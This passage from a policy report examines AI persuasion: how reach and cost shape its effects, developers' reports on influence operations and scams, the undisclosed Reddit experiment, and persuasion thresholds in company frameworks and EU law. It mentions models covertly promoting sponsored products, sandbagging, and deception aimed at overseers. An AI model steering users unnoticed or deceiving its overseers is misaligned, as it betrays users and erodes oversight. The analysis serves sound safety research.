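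500,000 × 0.03 × 0.40 = 6,000

The model persuades 25 times as many people in the second case, although it is no more persuasive. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change to the first case | People changed |
|---|---|
| None | 240 |
| 6 in 100 change position instead of 3 | 480 |
| Every change lasts until the vote | 600 |
| 0.9% finish a conversation instead of 2% | 108 |
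| Half of the million already talk to the model | 6,000 |

Persuasive skill varies fairly little. In the 2026 trials against human experts, the models moved attitudes less than three times as far as untrained laypeople did. As Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note, exposure to digital content varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure.

The two totals also belong to different threat models. An outside campaign can buy advertisements for its own chatbot, but it can't make people's everyday assistant argue its case. The company that runs the assistant could do that, and so could an intruder who changed the assistant's instructions.

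Neither total allows for opponents or for what would have happened anyway. If the other side's chatbot wins back 100 of the 240 people, and leaflets would have persuaded 60 of the rest, the model's net effect is 80 people. If both sides have equally good models, the effects may largely cancel out. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models would still have power, because they decide which positions a model will argue for.

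The effect of a single conversation is the most certain input. How much of that effect remains when people vote depends on the date of the vote, since only about 14% of the models' effect remained after five to ten months, which would reduce the 240 to 84. The effect on votes is less certain than the effect on opinions, because *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found no link between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour.

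The most uncertain inputs are how many people would talk to a campaign's chatbot without being paid, how opponents would respond, and how often such a conversation would replace some other form of persuasion. It is also unclear whether the effects of daily conversations add up. The figure of 6,000 includes the effect of only one conversation per person, even for someone who talks to the model hundreds of times a year.

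### The cost of changing one mind

In the first experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 5,198 people talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watched a three-minute video of a teacher, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower university fees that their state charges residents. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and the effect had shrunk to about 5 points five weeks later. The researchers then estimated what a conversation would cost outside a survey by advertising a chatbot on Meta's platforms.

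| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Estimated cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advert for a chatbot | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid participants from Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | $100 |

The last column is the cost of each contact divided by the share of people it persuades in the long run, which is $3.68 ÷ 0.05 for the first row. Only about five cents of the $3.68 paid for running the model. The rest went toward getting people's attention, so cheaper computing would barely lower the cost.

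On these figures the chatbot is cheaper than the advert, but the result depends on an assumption about how many people pay attention at home. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would remain on YouTube. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer, which reduced the video's effect from 5 points to 0.05, but they left the chatbot's effect at 5 points.

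At these prices, the advert's cost per person persuaded is $1 divided by the share of its effect that it keeps. At the median answer of 14%, that is about $7. The advert is cheaper than all three chatbot methods if it keeps more than about 2% of its effect. Someone who chooses to answer a chatbot is probably more attentive than someone waiting for a video to start, so the estimate of the chatbot's effect should be reduced less. It should still be reduced somewhat, because the researchers found that people recruited through Meta engaged less than those from Prolific. The study is therefore weak evidence that chatbots are the cheaper method.

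The paper's evidence on engagement is more useful. Of 8,253 people who saw the advert offering $1, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million American adults would gain an estimated 57,000 votes. Recruiting through Prolific would gain only about 5,500 because it has too few American users. A month of YouTube adverts would gain 21,000 votes under the 1% assumption and 294,000 at the median answer. These figures date from 2025, and newer models may persuade more of the people who reply. A model twice as persuasive would halve the cost per person persuaded, but the campaign would still need to find people willing to talk to it.

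### Influence operations that developers have caught

Developers publish threat reports about customers they have banned for misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including nine influence operations. Anthropic rated the reach of eight of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content confined to one community on one platform) to Category Six. One operation was in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement.

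Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on them, but few real readers seem to have responded. By contrast, the Category Four operation, in the Central African Republic, already had an audience. A Russian-speaking user wrote material with Claude that an FM radio station broadcast every day.

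OpenAI's findings are similar. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns that probably came from China, both in Category One. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the posting account was probably a main reason for the difference. The comparison isn't randomised, but it supports the view that exposure matters more than the writing.

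Several of the operations in Anthropic's report targeted elections. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, a user linked to Russian state media spread invented claims about the country's president. Anthropic matched some of the state-media users' output to published material, including a Telegram post with about 2,000 views, but could not tell how much of what the outlets produced involved Claude. Neither company estimates how many votes any operation changed, so these reports are evidence of attempts to influence elections but provide little evidence of any effect on the results.

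The low reach is partly because Anthropic shut down several operations before they could build an audience. Operators' own figures are also a poor guide. A platform built to manipulate Malaysian politics recorded millions of engagements for one official's account, but it also controlled about a thousand fake accounts that could produce engagement themselves.

Developers also can't see operations that run models on the operator's own computers. OpenAI describes a user connected to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The refusal may have been right, but it seems to have prevented little harm.

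The Breakout Scale measures how far an operation's content spreads, so an operation that seriously harmed a few dozen people could still get a low rating. One operation rated only Category Two, which Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, used Claude to study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold political conversations with his contacts in his name. Some of those contacts were in Iran, where revealing political views to the wrong person can be dangerous.

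### Fraud needs fewer people

A fraudster can make a living from a handful of successes, and each victim only has to believe the lie until the money arrives. In the referendum example, 600 people changed position before the effect began to fade. If they had sent money to a fraudster instead, all 600 would count as victims, even if they later stopped believing the fraudster.

OpenAI describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted young Indonesian men. The operators used ChatGPT to write adverts for a fake dating agency and showed them to people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram, where human operators and automated replies continued the conversation. A "mentor" then pressed him to pay for a series of tasks, each costing more than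 the last. Once the scammers had taken as much money as they could, they blocked him.

OpenAI thinks the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The company could not verify that estimate, which comes mostly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. Their inputs suggested they were taking in thousands of dollars a day. Targeted advertising seems to have driven much of the engagement, so the scammers had already reached potential victims before the model's ability to persuade them mattered.

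A second network posed as law firms that could recover money lost to earlier frauds. Its operators mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages, and also made fake lawyers' membership cards. Both kinds of scam are older than chatbots, and the gangs could have hired translators. The reports therefore show that models help fraudsters, but not how many victims would otherwise have kept their money.

### How far scarce attention protects people

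The sceptical case is strongest for political misinformation. Before language models, someone who wanted to read that an election had been stolen could already find more articles than they had time for. Adding thousands more doesn't create new demand, and the French agency's unread sites fit this account. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found large effects in their own trials, but they accept that existing attitudes and limited attention have long held back lasting changes of opinion, and that AI does not obviously remove either obstacle.

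People also discount sources they know to have a vested interest. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 British participants, found that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade made it less persuasive. Knowing that a persuader is a machine may offer less protection. In Chen, Kalla and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot was about as persuasive when it identified itself as an AI as when it claimed to be human. Disclosing the motive also can't protect people from covert campaigns if the operators succeed in hiding it, as they try to do.

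Low cost partly weakens the sceptic's argument, because an operator can afford more failures. If each campaign costs $100,000 and one in 100 finds an audience, the operator can expect to spend $10 million per success. If models cut the cost of a campaign to $1,000, the expected cost per success falls to $100,000 at the same success rate. The saving is smaller when most of the money goes on advertising.

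Trusted assistants are a better way to reach people, because their users come to them without being paid or chased. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested five leading models on 2,012 people who were choosing products. Moving sponsored products from a search page into a chat made little difference. Having the model actively promote them had about ten times the effect, and few participants noticed the steering. People usually care less about a choice between products than about a vote, so the size of the effect may not carry over to politics, but political persuasion through an assistant would still reach users without paying or chasing them.

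Users can't be relied on to notice when such an assistant misleads them. In trials by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied.

The sceptic's argument is also about averages, which can hide harm to a small group. In an electorate of a million, 240 votes are 0.024% and would decide only a very close result. But if 240 people lose their savings, each suffers a severe loss, however many others ignored the message.

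It is hard to predict who those people will be. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that scores on a questionnaire about susceptibility to persuasion were only weakly and inconsistently related to who was persuaded. People with more experience of a subject answered more accurately but were no better at resisting bad arguments about it. Willingness to think hard about arguments seemed to help more. A person's circumstances may be a better guide than their personality or knowledge. The fake law firms, for instance, looked for people who had recently lost money, and the FBI warned that the scam targeted the elderly.

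Overall, the evidence supports the sceptics on propaganda from unknown websites and accounts. It is much less reassuring about fraud, or about an assistant that people already consult every day.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

In a field experiment, researchers test persuasion where it normally happens, so they can observe whether people read a message and how others respond. A team from the University of Zurich ran one on r/ChangeMyView between November 2024 and March 2025. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* reports that the team posted AI-written comments from dozens of accounts without disclosing the research. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* puts the total at more than a thousand. The bots' invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor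 and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The experiment was one of four studies in a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation, a university spokeswoman told Ho (2025). The faculty's ethics committee reviewed the project beforehand. It warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were not legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Swissinfo compares the case with Facebook's secret experiment on users' moods, which caused a similar dispute in 2014.

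After the moderators revealed the experiment, Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but warned the principal investigator. The researchers then decided not to publish their results, so the forum's users were put at risk without the findings benefiting anyone.

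Users of this forum had asked strangers to challenge their opinions, but they had not agreed to take part in research. Researchers read every comment before it went up, which did not make up for the lack of consent. The best argument for the secrecy is that people may behave differently if they know they are in a persuasion study. The invented identities are even harder to defend, because the researchers could have tested the arguments without them, and a real survivor of assault might have confided in a fellow survivor who didn't exist.

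Even a published result would have had limited use for estimating harm. The forum's users had already chosen to read opposing arguments, and getting people to do that is the hardest step for a propagandist. Also, a user who publicly acknowledged that a reply had changed their mind would not have shown that the change lasted.

Researchers can get some of the same realism with consent. They could recruit forum users who agree that an AI may write some of the replies they receive over the next three months, then explain the study to them fully afterwards. These volunteers will be warier than the public, so the measured effect may be smaller than the real one. To measure engagement alone, researchers can advertise a chatbot openly and count the replies, as Chen, Kalla and colleagues did.

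### What monitoring after release can add

Monitoring can provide information that no trial does, such as who tries to misuse a model, for what purpose, and at what stage a person takes over from the model. It can also reveal threat models that the evaluators missed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an approach based on patterns of behaviour, because a single scam message can look harmless.

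A developer sees an operation being planned and written, while a social network sees it spread and a bank may see the payments. Anthropic says it can't see an operation once it goes live. Companies help fill this gap by sharing leads. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a network of fake political posts in Kenya, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp.

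The published cases can't yet give an evaluator a rate of misuse. Anthropic says it selected its most notable and novel cases, and a list of cases doesn't show how many operations nobody caught. Two separate lists would allow a rough estimate. Suppose a developer finds 20 operations that used its model on one social network. The network separately finds 30, which the developer's records confirm also used the model, and 6 operations are on both lists. The network has caught 6 of the developer's 20, or 30%. If it catches 30% of all such operations, the total is

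20 × 30 ÷ 6 = 100

The two companies have found 44 different operations between them, so about 56 remain undetected. The method assumes that the companies search independently. If they share tips, more operations will appear on both lists and the estimate will be too low. The estimate will also be too low if some operations are hard for both companies to detect.

Threat reports also lag behind the models. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its Fable or Mythos models. The record of low engagement therefore comes from less capable systems and can't show that a stronger model would be equally ineffective.

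Developers could measure some effects directly by first releasing a new version to a random half of their users. Comparing the two halves would show whether the new version led people to buy more sponsored products or spend more time in conversation. But if a company varied how hard its assistant tried to influence people without their agreement, it would be running the kind of experiment that Facebook and the Zurich team were criticised for.

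## Thresholds in company frameworks and European law

To decide whether to release a model, a developer needs a threshold as well as an estimate of harm. A threshold is a level of ability at which the developer has promised to act. The developer has to choose this level before seeing the results, because otherwise it can always find a reason to accept the latest score.

### From a harm to a warning mark

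Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind applies to its Gemini models, describes how the company sets thresholds. Google first identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm. This set becomes the critical capability level, and Google sets an alert threshold below it.

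Google needs an alert threshold because it doesn't run its full assessment continuously. The threshold should be low enough to flag any model line that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment, so it depends on how fast models improve and how precise the test is. Suppose the critical level is a 20-point shift in people's opinions, models gain at most 3 points between assessments, and chance could make a result 2 points too low. The alert threshold should then be 20 − 3 − 2 = 15 points. If the maximum gain doubles to 6 points, the threshold should drop to 12.

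When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Most plans include security and deployment measures. Security measures keep outsiders from stealing or altering the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Someone who stole the weights could retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Deployment measures include further safety training, monitoring and action against abusive accounts.

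Google may also raise the alert threshold as part of a response plan, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible if the original threshold was too low. But outsiders can check the change only if Google publishes both the old and new thresholds, and the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no value for the manipulation threshold.

Google runs the full assessment before it first releases a new model. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the gain could undermine the case for release. To detect such gains, Google looks at features such as model size and scores on general benchmarks, and it may run lighter versions of its risk tests. General benchmarks could easily miss a change in persuasiveness like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o.

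### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

OpenAI (2023) included persuasion among the four risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The persuasion category also covered deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information).

OpenAI compared models with human persuaders to ask what level of human persuasion a model would make easy to produce. Strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as a long personal conversation or a polished podcast. A model can produce persuasion up to its own level with almost no human effort.

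| Level | The model is as persuasive as | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with an average person | It would be like hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
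| Critical | Something able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | It could be used to control states or extract secrets |

OpenAI rated each model before and after safeguards. It could release a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing one only if that rating was high or lower. Restricting access to trusted customers could count as a safeguard. The company described its levels as speculative and expected to refine them.

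OpenAI later rated GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5 medium risk for persuasion in their system cards. GPT-4o's written arguments only just crossed from low to medium, while its voice stayed at low. Medium was the highest rating that allowed release, so these ratings didn't block any of the three models.

The levels were too far apart to be much use for tracking progress. The standard for medium was an average person in conversation, and the standard for the next level was someone who could change a country. Professional canvassers, advertising agencies and champion debaters fall between the two. A model could improve from average to world-class and still be rated medium.

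The high level was also difficult to test. A persuasion trial can compare a model with a canvasser, but a national leader's influence depends on their office, followers and press attention as well as their arguments, and a nine-minute conversation can't reproduce those advantages. An evaluator could have shown that a model had passed the medium standard, but had no agreed way to show that it had reached the high one.

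### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the first version in April 2025 and tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its criteria for a tracked category, which included a new and very high level of harm. It set the threshold for severe harm at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

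OpenAI didn't specify which criteria persuasion failed. The second column of this table gives OpenAI's five criteria, and the third applies them to the evidence on persuasion.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | How persuasion fares |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from the capability to severe harm | Probably passes, for example through mass fraud or a manipulated election |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Doubtful, because trials measure changes in opinion well but say little about reach |
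| Severe | A plausible path to harm on the scale OpenAI defines | Doubtful, because most known cases cause far less harm |
| Net new | An outcome that people couldn't achieve with the tools of 2021 at the same scale or cost | Arguable, because models mainly make old methods cheaper |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot feasibly prevent or repair | Mixed, because opinions drift back but stolen money often doesn't return |

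Severity is the hardest criterion to meet. A fraud that took $10,000 from each victim would need 20 million victims to cause $200 billion of damage. A manipulated election could do enormous harm without killing anyone or having a measurable cost, so a definition based on deaths and dollars will tend to exclude it.

OpenAI also gave reasons for handling persuasion elsewhere. It banned the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its rules for model behaviour prohibited manipulating political views. It was still studying models' persuasive abilities and investigating misuse, including influence operations. The company argued that many of the challenges required action across society, citing as examples its work on C2PA, a technical standard for recording where content came from, and its support for related state laws in Florida and California.

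Such records can help a journalist check an image or video. They protect chatbot users much less, because people may already know that a machine wrote the text and still be persuaded by it.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that many persuasion risks need a response from society, but argued this didn't excuse OpenAI from watching for the critical level. Society has no obvious defence against a model that can talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest. He also asked o3, an OpenAI model, to assess the change, and it recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

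That is the most convincing objection, because OpenAI created research categories for abilities that don't yet meet its criteria but could contribute to severe harm. Some of these abilities need better threat models and tests first, as persuasion does. OpenAI left persuasion out of this group, which contains five other abilities, including sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than it would in real use. Two of the five cover parts of the old persuasion category. Long-range autonomy includes social engineering that a model carries out without human direction, and undermining safeguards includes deception aimed at the systems that oversee a model, but neither covers a human propagandist who uses a model to persuade voters.

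OpenAI promised to publish information about its tests in each tracked category for major releases. It made no such promise for persuasion after removing it from those categories, though it could still publish persuasion results voluntarily.

Even if persuasion had stayed in the framework, OpenAI could still have released a persuasive model without strong assurance that its safeguards worked. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch judged the new version clearly better than the old one but complained that OpenAI didn't specify how certain it had to be about its safeguards.

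### Manipulation returns to OpenAI's list

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with European rules and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new document lists harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. The others are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model.

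The definition of harm is much broader than in the Preparedness Framework. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. A fraud that took $10,000 from each victim would reach $1 billion with 100,000 victims, 1/200 of the number in the $200 billion example.

OpenAI set three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. It called its approach exploratory and said that monitoring after release might address the risk better than testing beforehand. But OpenAI also described most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory and still published them. A provisional tier for persuasion would have given outsiders something to criticise and improve.

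Monitoring can find things that testing misses, but only once people have access to the model. Because monitoring can't measure how much more persuasive a new model is before anyone uses it, a preference for monitoring is a weak reason to have no testing threshold.

The Preparedness Framework may soon change. In August 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting it as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, also linked the rewrite to a new model, Astra, which had come close to a critical cyber threshold. OpenAI was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that the model had met that threshold. No replacement had appeared by early October. The reported reasons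 for the rewrite concerned hacking and control of models rather than persuasion.

### Google's exploratory level for manipulation

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google introduced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, keeps this level and still labels it exploratory.

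A model reaches the level if it can manipulate people well enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The changes must happen over the course of interactions with the model and must be reasonably expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

Google measures this additional harm against a world without generative AI. Comparing a new Gemini model with its predecessor therefore can't show whether the new model has reached the level. Comparisons with static cards or human persuaders are closer to that baseline, although neither measures the harm itself.

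The definition has no numbers and leaves the evaluator to interpret "systematically" and "substantially". "Systematically" could refer to the share of people a model influences, the range of subjects on which it succeeds, or how reliably the same approach works. "Substantially" could describe the size of a change or how long it lasts. Suppose one model moves almost everyone by 4 points on a 100-point scale, while another persuades 3% of people to hand over their savings and has no effect on the rest. The first is more systematic if the word refers to the share of people influenced, but the second does more harm. The evaluator would have to decide whether either model meets both conditions.

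The answer could also depend on when the effect is measured, because most of the models' effect in the trial against expert persuaders had faded five to ten months later. An evaluator concerned with a vote next week would need the immediate effect, while one concerned with lasting changes in political belief would need the effect that remains months later. "Identified high stakes contexts" also needs a list of those contexts, since Gemini 3 Pro's measured effects differed greatly between finance and health.

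Google could make the definition testable without claiming to know exactly where severe harm begins. For each context, it could publish a minimum effect on an action that requires some sacrifice, the share of people who must take that action, and how long after the conversation to measure it. Any figures would be partly arbitrary, but evaluators could then reach the same verdict from the same data.

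Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which are meant to catch significant but less than severe harm. Google set these for weapons of mass destruction and for models that could undermine human control, but not for manipulation. It therefore has no lower formal level for a model that could cause serious but limited manipulation, though its ordinary safety policies may still apply.

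### The recommended security and the acceptance test

Google recommends what it calls security level 2+ for a model that reaches the manipulation level. This is the second level of a scale developed by the research organisation RAND, plus defences against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. These defences include background checks, isolated environments for handling untrusted material, and a team that searches for intruders around the clock. Google recommends the same security for its weapons and cyber levels.

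Google doesn't think manipulation risks justify costly extra security, because harm would develop more slowly than in its other scenarios and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. The first reason is plausible for propaganda, which usually needs time to find an audience, but less convincing for fraud, where a victim can send money during the conversation. The second has little support so far, since neither labels nor familiarity with AI seems to protect people. Banks and social networks may provide better defences than individual vigilance.

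Google could still release a model that reached the critical level. It would prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough, and a governance body would review the remaining risk. That review can consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will get access, how often similar misuse has occurred and what other public models can do. If those models are equally capable and have few safeguards, Google considers the added risk of its own release likely to be low.

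For example, suppose fraudsters who use existing public models steal $500 million a year. A new model of similar ability might attract some of them and raise the total to $510 million. The added harm is $10 million, even though fraudsters might use the new model to steal much more than that. Measuring the added harm is reasonable if the aim is to judge the effect of one release.

If every developer judges its models by the risk they add to what is already available, the least careful company can weaken the standard for the rest. Once one company releases a dangerous model without good safeguards, all later releases add less risk. Google acknowledges that its recommendations will be effective only if the whole industry applies them.

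OpenAI has a similar provision for its tracked categories but attaches more conditions. Before relaxing its safeguards, it must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with high or critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions reduce the incentive to copy the weakest competitor, but they don't apply to persuasion because OpenAI no longer tracks it.

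### Anthropic, Meta, xAI and creative writing

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, set no threshold for persuasion. The company recognised the potential risk of highly persuasive models but considered the ability too poorly understood to include in its commitments. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, which OpenAI drew on when writing its five criteria, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's 2025 risk management framework limited how often a model could lie in one test but set no threshold for how well it could persuade. A limit on lying can't substitute for one on persuasion, because a model may be very persuasive without lying.

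None of these company frameworks has a threshold for creative writing. The closest is OpenAI's 2023 persuasion scale, which used articles and opinion pieces as standards but measured their effect on readers rather than their literary quality. The omission is reasonable in frameworks for catastrophic risk, because literary skill does little direct harm of that size. Lost income for authors and less varied writing are real concerns, but copyright law and studies of how people write are better suited to them than a framework designed to prevent mass casualties.

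Some dangerous uses of writing can fall under more than one category. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI mentioned scams and targeted phishing under persuasion, and phishing again under its cyber category.

### Harmful manipulation in the European Code

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model carries such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet those duties. In the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, the independent experts who led the drafting say they assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

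According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who sign must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The target must be a large population or a "high-stakes" decision-maker. A campaign to mislead millions of voters would fit, as would successfully manipulating one finance minister. A small romance scam probably wouldn't, even if it badly hurt its victims.

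EPD, a group that works on democracy, wanted a more concrete list of threats to elections and suggested including personalised political advertisements and fake voice calls that discourage people from voting. Such a list would make companies' assessments easier to compare, though it could encourage developers to test only for the listed threats.

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory has to analyse each risk and decide whether it is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, the signatory adds safeguards and assesses it again. The signatory's framework must include and justify the tiers used for these decisions and describe the safeguards planned for each tier. If the signatory has set tiers, it must also estimate when its models will exceed the highest one reached so far.

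The Code therefore requires companies to consider manipulation but does not set a common limit on how persuasive a model may be. Google can cite its exploratory level for manipulation. OpenAI lists the risk but has no tiers for it, so it cannot forecast when its models will reach one. This seems to fall short of the Code's aim that developers plan safeguards in advance, whatever regulators decide about formal compliance.

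The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. These companies have committed to assess manipulation even where their own safety policies leave it out. Meta declined to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but they can propose another way to do so.

### The ban in Article 5

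Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices instead of setting a capability threshold. Since February 2025, nobody may sell or use an AI system in the European Union that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques under certain conditions. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

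A separate ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a significantly harmful way. This could apply to a chatbot that pushes ruinous loans on people in debt, even if it says nothing false.

The bank chatbot that left out an exit fee shows how the conditions apply together. If the saver would have stayed had she known about the fee, the omission may have impaired her decision. A fee of £20 is unlikely to count as significant harm, but one of £20,000 might. The bank would have a stronger defence if the omission was an unforeseen error than if the bank had instructed the chatbot to hide the fee. The system's effect on her would matter much more than the model's general persuasiveness.

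Whether Article 5 bans a practice depends on the technique and the likely harm in a particular use. It can therefore apply to a weak model that deceives a vulnerable person, but may not apply to a much more persuasive model that gives good medical advice. Regulators can use it against a harmful product without proving that the underlying model is unusually capable. For the same reason, a developer can't use it as an early warning.

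### One finding, six verdicts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that language models out-persuade expert debaters, a result that is a good test of these definitions. The table applies the definitions to their trial as it was run, on ordinary policy issues with adults who had agreed to take part.

| Definition | Verdict on the finding | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 framework | Medium, so release is allowed | A debater is more persuasive than an average person but isn't a country-wide change agent |
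| OpenAI's 2025 framework | No verdict | OpenAI doesn't track persuasion |
| OpenAI's 2026 governance framework | Relevant risk, but no tier | OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring after release |
| Google's manipulation level | Probably not reached | The trial shows strong persuasion but not manipulation that leads to severe harm |
| European Code of Practice | Developers should consider it in their assessment | Each developer decides what level of risk is acceptable |
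| Article 5 of the AI Act | No sign of a banned practice | The conversations caused no known significant harm |

The rating under OpenAI's 2023 framework is the most debatable. Medium is the better rating for a campaign's own chatbot. The argument for high is that a model able to hold millions of expert-level conversations at once is arguably a country-wide change agent, even if each conversation is only somewhat better than a debater's. This fits OpenAI's original concern about making persuasion cheap, but it assumes that millions of people will take part, and very few of those who saw adverts for a political chatbot engaged with it. The case for high would be stronger for an assistant that millions of people already consult, if its owner made it argue for one side.

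Models are much further from the critical level, which concerns persuading "almost anyone" to act against their own interest. Only just under half of those who initially opposed a policy came to support it after talking to a model, and changing one's mind about a policy doesn't necessarily mean acting against one's interest.

Google's verdict depends on how much weight it gives to the word "manipulative". The models in the trial seem to have changed attitudes mainly by supplying more information, some of it wrong. The trial didn't establish how much of their effect came from weakening people's reasoning. The result would be more worrying if Google relied on the change in attitudes alone, as it largely relied on measured effects when assessing Gemini 3 Pro. Even then, Google would need evidence from high-stakes decisions and a credible path to severe harm.

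Even if Google decided that such a model had reached the level, it could still justify release under the acceptance test. The trial included leading models from other companies, so a fraudster or campaign could already get similar persuasive ability elsewhere. Evidence that many models are highly persuasive would increase concern about persuasion overall but reduce the estimated risk added by releasing any one of them.

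Several verdicts would change if criminals used an equally persuasive model to sell a fake investment to 150,000 people, who lost $10,000 each, or $1.5 billion in total. Article 5 would very probably apply in Europe, because the criminals used deception and caused significant harm. The loss would also exceed the $1 billion figure in OpenAI's governance framework if it counted as a single incident, but it would be less than 1% of the $200 billion used above to illustrate severe harm under the Preparedness Framework. The model could still be rated medium on the 2023 scale, since OpenAI expected a model at that level to be a significant aid to typical scams.

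## Choosing between release, restriction and pause

A developer that has set a threshold knows when it must act, but it still has to choose what to do. It could watch for misuse, change how the model replies, remove a feature or stop training altogether. Outsiders can check the choice more easily if the developer answers five questions in order and publishes the answers:

1. Can the evidence rule out serious harm, with a margin for error?
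2. What would the release add to what people can already get?
3. Which measure would block the path to harm?
4. Who decides?
5. What finding would reverse the decision?

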